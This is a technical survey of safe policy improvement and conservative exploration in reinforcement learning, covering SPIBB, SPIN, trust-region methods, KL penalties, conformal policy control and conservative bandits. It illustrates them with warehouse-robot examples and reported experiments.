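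How much SPIBB helps depends on the baseline. On randomly generated problems with a very good baseline, only the SPIBB algorithms remained safe in the worst 1% of runs. With a poor baseline, ordinary reinforcement learning was safe and performed better on average, while SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. A neural-network version was also tested on a simulated helicopter, where exact states never recur, so it counted similar states instead. Once the threshold reached 8, it improved both the average result and the worst 10% of runs.

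### What later work improved

The abrupt jump from 1% to 100% in the warehouse comes from the hard threshold. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the threshold with a limit, ε, on how far the new policy can move from the deployed one in each state. The size of the change in each action's probability is multiplied by the uncertainty about that action, and the products must add up to no more than ε. With the earlier uncertainties of 0.043 for the main aisle and 0.43 for the shortcut, a limit of 0.1 lets the robot raise its use of the shortcut from 1% to about 22%. The theoretical guarantee is looser, but the soft version often found better policies.

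Both versions require the baseline's action probabilities, which are unknown if the logs record human decisions. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) estimate them from how often each action occurs in each state. They prove that the guarantee still holds with a larger ζ and a higher chance of failure, and that the extra loss shrinks as the number of trajectories grows. In their experiments, estimating the baseline reduced performance only slightly.

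Newer methods also need less data. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pool observations of different state–action pairs when the designer knows that the pairs follow the same probabilities. If ten aisles are equally likely to be blocked, ten trips down each aisle give 100 observations of the same probability. They also remove actions that no optimal policy would use. Together, these techniques cut the data required by several orders of magnitude in some tests. However, pooling makes the method more vulnerable to local changes, because a new obstruction in one aisle means that the ten no longer share a probability.

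The theory has improved less. The tightest bound that Engelen and colleagues cite still requires about 13 million observations per pair for the small grid above. Galesloot and colleagues, whose 2026 work on shields builds on SPIBB, also say the full guarantee requires substantial data.

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the theory from fixed logs to online learning with neural networks. It proves that an update improves the policy if the new policy stays close enough to the current one and a learned model of the environment is accurate enough. On a benchmark of 57 Atari games, its algorithm matched or beat the widely used PPO algorithm. The benchmark tests only performance, since a lower score in a game harms nobody.

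### Forecasting when performance drifts

None of these methods checks whether its data are still current. SPIBB gives 1,000 trips from before a forklift route changed the same weight as 1,000 trips from last week. Chandak and colleagues address gradual change with SPIN, an algorithm that tests a candidate policy on its predicted future performance instead of its past average.

The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose the main aisle earned 8.0, 7.8, 7.6 and 7.4 points per trip over four weeks, while estimates for the shortcut rose by 0.1 a week, from 7.4 to 7.7. The main aisle has the higher average, 7.7 against 7.55. But if both trends continue for another week, the shortcut will earn 7.8 and the main aisle 7.2.

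SPIN uses importance sampling to estimate what a policy would have earned in each past episode. It weights each reward by only the likelihood ratios up to that step, which leaves out the noise from later ratios. It then fits a smooth curve to these estimates by regression and extends the curve to future episodes.

SPIN measures the uncertainty of the forecast with a *wild bootstrap*. It takes the gap between each estimate and the fitted curve, flips the sign of each gap at random, adds the gaps back to the curve, and fits a new curve to the result. Repeating this several hundred times shows how much the forecast would vary with different noise. Because each gap stays with its own episode, the method can handle estimates that are much noisier in some episodes than in others.

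SPIN deploys a candidate only if the lower bound on its forecast is higher than the upper bound on the baseline's. Each bound has an error rate of α/2, so the total error rate is at most α. This test resembles the comparison that Petrik and colleagues found too conservative, since noise that affects both policies equally still widens both intervals. The wild-bootstrap intervals also reach the stated confidence only as the number of episodes grows without limit.

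Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system in which users' interests changed with the seasons, and on a diabetes simulator in which the patient's response to insulin varied. They set α to 5% and averaged the results over 1,000 settings of the algorithm. The two methods with a safety test split their data equally between the search and the test, while the method without one used all its data for the search. The table gives the recommender results, with improvement over the baseline on a normalised scale.

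| Speed of change | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worse policy deployed** | | | | |
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Test that assumes no change | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecast with no safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| **Improvement over baseline** | | | | |
| SPIN | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Test that assumes no change | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Forecast with no safety test | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

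SPIN slightly exceeded its 5% target at the two highest speeds but did far better than the alternatives. At speed 3, forecasting without a test gave about the same average improvement as SPIN but deployed a worse policy almost six times as often. When nothing changed, SPIN missed about a quarter of the possible improvement because it was conservative.

Surprisingly, the test that assumed no change failed most often when change was slow. Slow change left its intervals narrow even though its conclusions were wrong, while faster change made its estimates noisier and its intervals wider, so it approved fewer updates. In the diabetes simulator, both tests produced similar improvements, but only SPIN kept its failure rate near 5%. It did so even though performance there did not exactly follow the kind of curve that SPIN fits, which is encouraging.

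### Why a sudden change defeats the test

SPIN's guarantee holds only if performance changes smoothly and for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions. The second condition fails when the environment reacts to those actions, so that case needs separate treatment.

To see why smoothness matters, suppose the shortcut has earned about 10 points per trip for 100 days, and then a new forklift route cuts this to 4 overnight. Just before the change, all the estimates are near 10, the fitted curve is flat and the interval is narrow. The wild bootstrap uses only past errors, and none of them is close to six points. SPIN may therefore approve the shortcut with high confidence the day before it becomes the worse route.

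The problem continues after the first bad results arrive. After five days at 4 points, a flat curve fitted to all 105 days still forecasts about 9.7. A more flexible curve can bend towards the new results but may predict a further fall or a recovery when neither is coming. Discarding all data from before the change removes the bias but leaves very little data. At 50 trips a day, a baseline that takes the shortcut 1% of the time takes it only two or three times in five days. The perturbation bound from the previous section allows for sudden changes of known size, but it is usually too loose to distinguish between two policies.

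### What a refusal to update protects

With so little data, an update will normally fail a sound test. As with the collisions in the main aisle, keeping the deployed policy avoids the risk from policy shift but not the harm from environment shift.

The usual measure of safety does not capture this harm. Chandak and colleagues count a violation only when the deployed policy performs worse than the baseline would have in the same episode. An algorithm that never updates the baseline therefore has no violations, however badly the baseline performs.

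In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues instead used a fixed standard. Every candidate had to match an estimate of the initial policy's performance, which they did not revise later. Suppose that estimate is 8 points, and a change in the warehouse lowers the main aisle's score to 7 and the shortcut's to 7.5. A test against the baseline's current score of 7 accepts the shortcut, given enough data. A test against the old estimate rejects it, even though it is an improvement, but also shows that neither route still delivers the performance the operator was promised.

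The operator can also apply a fixed standard to the baseline. This doesn't require reweighting the baseline's own logs, because every importance weight is 1.

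## How far may one update move the policy?

The tests described so far apply to a finished candidate. A designer can also limit the update itself, so that the new policy stays close enough to the deployed one for the old evidence to remain useful. Theory specifies how close the two policies must be, but for long tasks it permits only tiny changes, and almost nobody follows it.

### Why a promising change can backfire

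The natural way to judge a change is by its *advantage*. The advantage A_π(s, a) is the extra return from taking action a in state s and then going back to policy π, compared with following π throughout. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an identity, now known as the performance difference lemma, that expresses the gap between any two policies in terms of advantages. With the environment held fixed and R(π) as the expected return,

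R(π′) − R(π) = (1 / (1 − γ)) · E[A_π(s, a)], with s drawn from ρ_π′ and a from π′.

E stands for an average, and ρ_π′(s) is the share of time the new policy π′ spends in state s, with later steps discounted.

This holds because we can switch from π to π′ one step at a time. The robot follows π′ for only the first step and π afterwards, then π′ for the first two steps, and so on. Each extension changes the return by the advantage of one more action, discounted and averaged over the states that π′ has reached by then. Adding up these changes gives the lemma.

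The lemma is exact, but it averages over the states that π′ visits, and these are unknown because π′ has not been run yet. Designers therefore average over the states that the old policy visited, which are in the logs. This average, called a surrogate, can be badly wrong.

Suppose the deployed policy takes the shortcut on 1% of trips and drives slowly in it, while the candidate always takes the shortcut and drives fast. A trip down the main aisle earns 8 points. A trip through the shortcut earns 10 at low speed but only 5 at high speed, because the robot hits things. Training can easily produce such a candidate, since the logs contain so few shortcut trips that a mistake there hardly affects the average.

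Ignoring discounting, the deployed policy averages 8.02 points. Choosing the shortcut has an advantage of 1.98, and driving fast inside it has an advantage of −5. The surrogate applies the −5 only to the 1% of trips on which the deployed policy reached the shortcut, so it predicts a gain of 1.98 − 0.01 × 5 = 1.93 points. But the candidate drives fast inside the shortcut on every trip, so it averages 5 − 1.98 = 3.02 points less than the deployed policy.

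Conservative policy iteration, Kakade and Langford's algorithm, guards against this by mixing a little of the new policy into the old. In every state, the robot follows the new policy with probability m and the old one otherwise:

π_mix(a|s) = (1 − m) π(a|s) + m π′(a|s).

In the example, the true change in the average is 1.93m − 4.95m².

| Share of the new policy, m | Predicted change | True change |
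|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.19 | +0.14 |
| 0.2 | +0.39 | +0.19 |
| 0.4 | +0.77 | −0.02 |
| 1 | +1.93 | −3.02 |

The predicted gain grows with m, while the hidden loss grows with m². To incur that loss, the robot must make two new choices on the same trip, entering the shortcut and speeding up inside it, and for small m this rarely happens. The general bound, slightly simplified, has the same shape:

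R(π_mix) − R(π) ≥ mĀ / (1 − γ) − 2γεm² / (1 − γ)².

In each state, the new policy's actions have an average advantage. Ā is the mean of this average over the states the old policy visits, and ε is its largest absolute value in any state.

Kakade and Langford use this bound to derive a mixing share m that guarantees an improvement. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 100. If the new policy's actions are on average 10 points better, which is a huge advantage, their formula gives m = 0.00025. The robot would then follow the new policy on one step in 4,000, for a guaranteed gain of 0.125 points. They also assume that the designer can restart the system in chosen states to collect data where the current policy seldom goes, which is possible in a simulator but not in a working warehouse.

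### The trust-region bound

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) found mixtures too unwieldy for practical use, so in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* they extended the bound to any new policy. They replaced m with the *total variation distance* between the old and new policies, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in action probabilities. If the robot's use of the shortcut rises from 10% to 30%, the distance in that state is 0.2. The random draws of two policies at distance D can be paired so that the policies choose different actions with probability D, which makes D the chance of doing something new, as m was. With D as the largest distance in any state, the penalty becomes 4γεD²/(1 − γ)², where ε is now the largest absolute advantage of any single action.

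Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) measures the change in policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The trust region is the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ. With a divergence of 0.01 in one state, the robot can raise its use of a route from 50% to about 57%, or from 1% to about 2.7%.

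However, a small average divergence still allows a large change in a rarely visited state, because the average weights each state by how often the old policy visits it. A state that takes up only 0.1% of the robot's time can have a divergence of nearly 10, which is enough to go from almost never taking an action to always taking it. This matters for a pessimistic policy because the states it seldom visits are the ones it was avoiding.

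Schulman and colleagues used the average as a heuristic. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved a bound that holds for it and applied the bound to costs. Write C(π) for the expected discounted cost. The argument has four steps:

1. By the performance difference lemma, C(π′) − C(π) is the average cost advantage over the states that π′ visits, divided by 1 − γ.
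2. Replace those states with the ones that π visits. If the two state distributions differ by Δ, summed over all states, the error is at most ε_CΔ/(1 − γ). Here ε_C is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage.
3. A different action now can change every later state. Adding up these discounted effects gives Δ ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation distance.
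4. If the average KL divergence is at most δ, then Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the average total variation distance to √(δ/2).

Multiplying the pieces together gives √(2δ)γε_C/(1 − γ)². Achiam and colleagues' algorithm, CPO, looks for the update with the best surrogate reward among the policies that stay in the trust region and have a predicted cost within the limit d. The true cost of the new policy is therefore at most

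d + √(2δ) γε_C / (1 − γ)².

For δ = 0.01, ε_C = 1 and γ = 0.99, the worst-case excess is about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, the total cannot exceed 100, so the guarantee rules nothing out. To bring the worst-case excess down to 1, the designer would need δ ≈ 0.000000005, which lets the robot raise its use of a route from 50% to 50.005%.

The factor 1/(1 − γ)² also appeared in the perturbation bound for a changed environment, where the effects of each diversion accumulate in the same way.

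The bound is loose, but an update within the trust region can still raise the expected cost sharply. Suppose one manoeuvre wedges the robot in a doorway permanently, and every later step incurs a cost of 1. The deployed policy tries this manoeuvre once in 10,000 steps, for an expected cost of about 1. An update within a trust region of δ = 0.01 can raise that rate to 0.37% and the expected cost to about 27. CPO would predict a cost of about 36 for this update and reject it if the cost limit were any lower, provided the critic is accurate. But the critic has to learn about the doorway from a manoeuvre that occurs about five times in 50,000 steps.

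### Why practice takes larger steps

Schulman and colleagues drop the penalty their theory recommends, because it would make the steps "very small", and choose δ by hand instead. Achiam and colleagues do the same, as does *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), a later algorithm for limits that apply in every state. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends CPO's analysis, points out that the bound still loosens as γ approaches 1 unless δ also shrinks, and that it ignores errors in estimating advantages and costs from samples.

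Large steps nevertheless worked well in CPO's experiments. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. They used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995. With these values, the bound allows an excess of about 5,600 when ε_C = 1, while the cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. CPO kept the cost close to its limit in all five combinations of robot and task, and followed the limit almost exactly in the two simplest. In most of these tasks, CPO constrained a stricter cost that also counted the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

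The theory was so far off because it has to cover environments full of doorways like the one above, and these tasks had few. CPO also collects a fresh batch of data before each update, so it can correct an overshoot at the next one. If the estimated cost of a proposed update exceeds the limit, the algorithm shrinks the step. If the current policy is already so far over the limit that no allowed step can satisfy it, the next update only reduces the cost. Correcting an overshoot afterwards is fine in a simulator, where the overshoot harms nobody, but on a warehouse floor it can cause a collision before the next update.

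PPO, the algorithm that served as the yardstick in the Atari experiments with *Deep SPI*, keeps even less of the theory. As *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) explains, TRPO is expensive because every update requires solving a constrained optimisation problem. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) replaces the constraint with a change to the objective. For an action with likelihood ratio r and advantage A, PPO maximises the average of

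min( rA, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A ),

where "clip" means that any ratio outside the range from 1 − c to 1 + c counts as the nearest end of the range.

With c = 0.2, if an action had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage, its score rises with its probability up to 0.12 and then stays flat, so raising the probability further gains nothing. Taking the minimum makes the objective pessimistic. If the probability of an action with a negative advantage has risen from 0.10 to above 0.12, the full loss still applies and training pushes the probability back down.

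Clipping removes the incentive for a large change without forbidding one. The same network sets the probabilities in every state, so an update that improves the policy at one junction can push the probability ratio at another well past 1.2. The usual theorem also needs an accurate critic, which clipping does not provide. The approach is still standard. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximate trust region that avoids TRPO's computational cost, and *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) still uses the TRPO bound to analyse updates to agents built on language models.

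### What a KL penalty does in language-model training

Language-model training often adds another restraint. The policy is the model, the context is a prompt and the action is a whole response. Developers start from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and maximise

average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The penalty discourages responses that the reference model would hardly ever give. For a fixed prompt, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

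This formula shows how much protection the penalty offers. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and a harmless one otherwise, and a flawed reward function scores the harmful answer one point higher. With λ = 1, the trained model gives the harmful answer 2.7% of the time. This rises to 60% with λ = 0.2 and 99.6% with λ = 0.1. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving λ.

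So a given λ does not correspond to a fixed level of risk. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of KL weights, trust-region sizes and likelihood-ratio limits. A user wants to specify "at most 5% harmful answers", but the algorithm takes a number whose effect on harm nobody knows in advance. To choose that number, the designer has to train with several values and run each resulting policy to measure its risk, although a safety limit is supposed to make such trials unnecessary.

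### From a likelihood ratio to a risk

A limit on the likelihood ratio gives a direct bound on risk. Suppose a certificate guarantees that at most 1% of the old policy's 100-step runs end in a collision, and the new policy never gives any action more than 1.01 times its old probability. The transition probabilities cancel, as they do in importance sampling, so any run is at most 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as before. At most about 2.7% of runs can then end in a collision. This bound doesn't depend on a critic or on γ.

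The length of the run is again the problem, because the ratio applies at every action. If the limit per action is 1.05 instead of 1.01, the bound on collisions is 132%, which is useless because it exceeds 100%. The limit can be much larger for a single decision, where the ratio applies only once.

Prinster and colleagues work with single decisions of this kind. In each round, an agent sees a context, chooses an action and observes a loss, such as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The user sets a tolerance α for the average loss. The designer has a safe policy π₀, data from running it, and an optimised policy π_t that may or may not be safe. Their method builds a compromise between the two policies:

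π^(β)(a|x) ∝ min( π_t(a|x), β · π₀(a|x) ).

In words, it caps each action's probability under the optimised policy at β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A very small β caps every action, which gives back the safe policy, while a very large β leaves the optimised policy unchanged.

The designer could estimate the risk for many values of β and pick the boldest that looks safe. That would repeat the mistake of testing 20 candidates and keeping the luckiest. Conformal methods, which set a threshold from held-out data without assuming a model of how those data arose, offer a more careful search:

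1. Start with a β so small that the policy is the safe one.
2. Reweight the logged losses by how much more or less likely each action is under π^(β) than under the policy that generated the data.
3. Add one imaginary observation with the largest possible weight and the largest possible loss.
4. If the weighted average loss is at most α, raise β and repeat. At the first failure, stop and use the last β that passed.

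Raising β doesn't always raise the risk, so a β larger than the first one that fails might still pass, but the search excludes it. If even the smallest β fails, the agent keeps the safe policy.

### A worked example

At one junction, the safe policy takes the main aisle on 90% of trips and the shortcut on 10%. The optimised policy reverses these shares. A violation means passing within a metre of a worker, and the operator tolerates violations on up to 5% of trips. In 1,000 logged trips under the safe policy, violations occurred on 9 of the 900 trips down the main aisle and 10 of the 100 through the shortcut.

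With β = 0.5, the cap for the main aisle is 0.45, which leaves the optimised policy's 0.10 unchanged. The cap for the shortcut is 0.05, which cuts 0.90 down to 0.05. Rescaling gives the main aisle 67% of trips and the shortcut 33%. Each logged shortcut trip now has a weight of 0.33/0.10 = 3.33, and each main-aisle trip has a weight of 0.67/0.90 = 0.74. The weighted violations come to 40 out of 1,000, or 4.0%. The imaginary trip adds a violation with weight 3.33, which raises the estimate to 4.3%.

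| β | Trips through the shortcut | Reweighted violation rate | With the imaginary trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| 0.6 | 37.5% | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| 0.7 | 41% | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 90% | 9.1% | 9.9% |

The search stops at 0.7 and deploys the policy for 0.6, so the robot takes the shortcut on 37.5% of trips. A finer grid would reach about 40%. With only 100 logged trips and one violation on each route, the imaginary trip would matter much more, and the limit would be about 21%.

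Because rescaling comes after the cap, the final likelihood ratio can exceed β. In the table, at β = 0.6, the robot takes the shortcut 3.75 times as often as the safe policy does. β is therefore a setting to calibrate.

High-confidence policy improvement, the gate from Thomas and colleagues, would presumably have rejected this optimised policy and returned nothing. Conformal policy control instead makes the policy milder until it is acceptable. The agent draws an action from one of the two policies and accepts or rejects it at random, with odds that make the accepted actions follow π^(β). This takes extra computation on each decision, but the agent doesn't need to calculate the rescaled probabilities, which would be impossible over a set such as all possible sentences.

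### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem states that the expected loss of the deployed policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε₁,

where B is the largest possible loss. The last term, ε₁, measures stability: it bounds how much the chosen β changes on average, relative to its own size, when one observation is swapped for another. It need not be negligible. With α = 5%, B = 1 and ε₁ = 0.02, the bound is 6.9%. In the warehouse example, one more or one fewer violation in the shortcut would move the best β by about a fifth, although such trips make up only 1% of the logs, so the average change is much smaller.

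Proofs of this kind usually also require the loss to vary smoothly with the setting, and whether it does depends on an environment nobody fully knows. Here the cap ensures that it does, because doubling β changes the probability of any action by at most a factor of two, whatever the environment.

The remaining assumptions matter more. The safe policy's true risk must already be within α. The two policies must also overlap, as in importance sampling. If the safe policy never takes the shortcut, no value of β lets the robot try it. The theorem also requires exact weights. After several rounds these take too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues approximate the past policies by a single mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples.

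This theorem bounds the risk averaged over contexts and possible calibration sets. Some calibration sets can therefore produce a policy with a risk above α, as long as lower risks from other sets offset it. Thomas and colleagues' test instead limits the probability of accepting a bad policy. Because the theorem also averages over contexts, one type of trip can be much more dangerous than the rest.

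An update can also improve the average outcome while harming some individuals. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, consider a treatment that benefits 60% of people and harms the other 40% by the same amount. Many doctors would refuse to give it to everyone, even though it improves the average. Their method limits the probability that a new person receives the treatment and ends up worse off than without it. Nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated, so they calibrate the method with observable stand-ins for harm. In a randomised experiment, the limit holds for finite samples without any model of the outcomes. Treating a random 5% of people would also keep the harm rate below 5%, much as a small mixing share limits harm in conservative policy iteration, but it would help few of those who could benefit. The method's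 guarantee, too, requires new people to come from the same population as the data.

### Three experiments

Prinster and colleagues first tested the calibration idea on medical question answering, with a threshold in place of a policy. Each of a language model's answers was split into claims with confidence scores, and the task was to drop doubtful claims so that few of the remaining ones were false. A stricter threshold can raise the share of false claims. If one true and one false claim remain and the threshold removes the true one, the share rises from 50% to 100%. Over 25 random splits of the data, their method kept the average share of false claims at or below every target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives, often many more.

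The second experiment did control a policy, which chose the data points a learner added to its training set in three prediction tasks: robot arm motion, aircraft wing noise and health care use. Prinster and colleagues designed the constraint so that the points that looked most informative tended to be infeasible. Conformal policy control kept the violation rate at the 20% target while prediction errors fell. In some cases the errors ended up lower than without control.

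In the third experiment, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, which were scored by an artificial function that imitates biological molecule design. Some sequences were infeasible, like a protein that no cell can produce. After each round, the researchers trained the model further on its own results. More than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible without control. With control, the infeasible share followed the chosen tolerance, and the scores still improved. The training method, direct preference optimisation, is derived from the KL-penalised objective described above, so the result is also recent evidence that such a penalty doesn't keep a risk low unless it is calibrated for that purpose.

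Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better scores than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials on impossible sequences. But a policy that fails on more than 60% of attempts is acceptable only where failure does no more than waste a trial. None of the three experiments put anyone at risk, and none tested tolerances as low as a warehouse or hospital would have to set for serious harm.

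### Many small steps in a changing world

Limiting each update does not limit the total change over many updates. If each update may multiply an action's probability by up to 1.2, then 25 updates can raise the robot's use of the shortcut from 1% to 95%. About 20 trust-region steps with δ = 0.01 can raise it from 1% to 99%. Whether the policy can move this far depends on which policy the method measures each change from.

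| Method | What it restrains | Measured from |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy iteration | Share of the new policy in the mixture | Latest policy |
| TRPO and CPO | Average KL divergence | Latest policy |
| PPO | Incentive to change the likelihood ratio | Latest policy |
| KL penalty in language-model training | Average KL divergence | Reference model, usually the original |
| Conformal policy control | Capped likelihood ratio | Original safe policy |

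CPO is a partial exception, because its cost limit d stays the same however far the policy drifts. Each new policy's estimated cost has to be within that limit.

It makes sense to measure each update from the latest policy, because that policy collected the newest data and the surrogate is accurate only near the policy that collected its data. *Learning to Constrain Policy Optimization with Virtual Trust Region* (2022) warns that anchoring to any other policy normally breaks the guarantee of steady improvement, and uses two trust regions at once to preserve it. A designer can also add a hard cap on the total distance from the original policy. Achiam and colleagues' worst-case bound still holds under such a cap, because its proof only needs the current policy to be one of the allowed choices.

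No choice of anchor deals with environment shift. Write P for the environment of the certificate and P′ for the present one. The total change in expected cost splits into two parts:

C(π′, P′) − C(π, P) = [C(π′, P′) − C(π, P′)] + [C(π, P′) − C(π, P)].

Limits on the update control only the first bracket, the effect of policy shift. They also rely on a prediction of that effect from data collected in P, and the prediction can be wrong. Prinster and colleagues explicitly assume a stationary environment and advise recalibration if the mix of incoming contexts begins to change. A warehouse could violate that assumption even if its layout stayed the same, for example by scheduling more trips at night, when more people are on the floor.

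Suppose a new forklift route raises the violation rate in the main aisle from 1% to 6%, while the shortcut stays at 10%. The old logs still give an estimate of 4.7% for the policy with β = 0.6, so it passes. Its actual rate is 7.5%, compared with 1.9% for the safe policy before the change. The update accounts for 1.1 percentage points of that 5.6-point increase, and the forklifts account for the other 4.5. Lowering β can't bring the robot back within the tolerance, because even the safe policy now has a violation rate of 6.4%.

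## How much can a deployed system afford to explore?

The methods described so far rely on data from earlier policies, so they can't evaluate a shortcut that the robot has never taken. The robot has to try it, and those trips may go badly. *Conservative exploration* limits the total reward lost to such trials. The learner may try uncertain actions only while its total reward stays above (1 − α) times what the baseline would have earned, where α is the fraction of that reward the operator is willing to risk.

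### Saving up for experiments

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, start from a fictional company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. They model this as a *multi-armed bandit*, a decision problem with only one state. In each round the learner picks one of several actions, called arms, and receives a random reward. The company knows the average reward μ₀ of its default arm from long use, and the other arms are untested. After every round t, the learner must satisfy

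total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t.

The learner's budget is the gap between its cumulative reward and the floor. Suppose the default earns μ₀ = 0.8 per round and α = 0.1, so the floor rises by (1 − α)μ₀ = 0.72 per round. Each default round then adds 0.08 to the budget, while a round with no reward subtracts 0.72. After 100 default rounds the budget is 8, which is enough for 11 rounds with no reward. The cumulative reward after those 111 rounds is 80, just above the floor of 79.92. An arm that earns 0.6 reduces the budget by only 0.12 per round, so the same budget would allow 66 rounds of it. An arm that earns more than 0.72 adds to the budget.

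The learner doesn't know beforehand which kind of arm it is about to try. Conservative UCB, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, therefore keeps an upper and a lower confidence bound for each arm's average reward. In each round it takes three steps:

1. Pick the arm with the highest upper bound, which is the one that could plausibly be best.
2. Work out the budget on the assumption that this arm, and every untested arm played earlier, earns only its lower bound.
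3. Play the arm if that budget is not negative. Otherwise play the default.

A new arm has a lower bound of zero, so with the numbers above the algorithm must play nine default rounds before its first experiment. If the arm does well, its lower bound rises, and the algorithm revalues the arm's earlier trials at the higher bound. This frees some of the budget for further experiments.

### The price in regret

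A learner's *regret* is the difference between what the best arm would have earned and what the learner earned. Leaving out logarithms, the regret of ordinary UCB over n rounds with K untested arms is at most of order √(Kn). Conservative UCB adds a term of order K/(αμ₀), which doubles when α is halved but matters less as n grows. Wu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm that meets the condition must have extra regret of about this size.

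A more obvious method plays the default arm until the budget could cover the worst regret that UCB might ever have, then runs UCB freely. This delays exploration much longer. If that worst case is 400 points, the learner needs 400/0.08 = 5,000 default rounds before its first experiment.

In simulations with α = 0.1, the default arm earned 0.5 on average, one alternative earned 0.6 and three others earned 0.4. Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB. Another algorithm explored early, which gave it lower regret but also made it break the condition in the first rounds.

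*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) gives more recent figures, for learners that offer two items at a time and learn from which one people prefer. One conservative algorithm always kept at least 99.1% of the baseline's cumulative score, with 1.39 times the regret of its unconstrained version. A learner that never explored was also safe, but it had 3.5 times the regret of the conservative algorithm. A second conservative algorithm had 2.69 times the regret of its unconstrained version, but that unconstrained version began at 86% of the baseline's score and stayed below the required level for about 190 rounds.

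### When returning to the baseline doesn't help

An exploratory policy in an MDP can leave the agent in a state from which the baseline performs badly, whereas a failed experiment in a bandit leaves the default arm as good as it was before. Suppose a robot's baseline earns 0.8 per step on its usual round, and an experiment leaves the robot in a distant annex. The baseline needs 20 steps to drive back and earns nothing on the way, so each of those steps takes 0.72 out of the budget instead of adding 0.08. The trip uses up 14.4 points, which take 180 ordinary steps to recover.

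Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this makes the condition itself hard to state. Comparing the long-run average rewards of the policies would ignore the journey from the annex. Comparing the rewards actually received would be too strict, because even the optimal policy can fall short through bad luck. One could average over everything the learner might have done, but the learner sees only one run and can't estimate that average. They settled on the expected reward of the particular sequence of policies that the learner ran:

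E[reward of π₁, …, π_t, run in that order] ≥ (1 − α) · E[reward of the baseline over t steps].

Both sides begin in the original starting state, so the learner has to pay for any bad state it gets itself into.

The CUCRL2 algorithm puts confidence intervals around the rewards and transitions, then looks for the policy with the highest average reward in any environment consistent with those intervals. Before running that policy, it checks that the total reward would stay high enough. For this check, it values each exploratory policy in the least favourable environment its data allowed and subtracts an allowance for a bad starting state. If the total is too low, it runs the baseline instead.

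The regret grows as √T over T steps, the same order as without the condition. But the learner may have to follow the baseline for on the order of √T steps, whereas in a bandit this number hardly grows with time. The proof also assumes that the MDP is *ergodic*, meaning that under any policy the agent eventually gets from every state to every other. This excludes the doorway from the previous section, where the robot could wedge itself permanently. Even without permanent traps, the bound on baseline steps includes a term that grows with the square of the longest expected travel time between two states.

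Separate episodes make the problem easier, because a reset returns the agent to the starting state, so a bad episode can't spoil the next one. The number of baseline episodes then grows only logarithmically.

Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a simulated stockroom whose manager decides each month how many items to order. The baseline earned 0.565 per step, about 94% of the optimum. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 always met the condition. The unconstrained algorithm learned faster but often violated it during the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small.

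### A floor under every episode

A cumulative budget is awkward when something more serious than revenue is at stake, because it lets good past performance offset a long run of bad outcomes. A hospital, for example, can't justify harming today's patients by pointing to the ones it treated well last year. In the bandit example, the budget after 10,000 uneventful rounds is 800 points, enough for 1,111 rounds in a row with no reward.

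*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires the expected return of every episode to reach a fixed minimum. The learner can't use surplus return from one episode to offset a shortfall in a later one, so it has to limit the risk within each episode.

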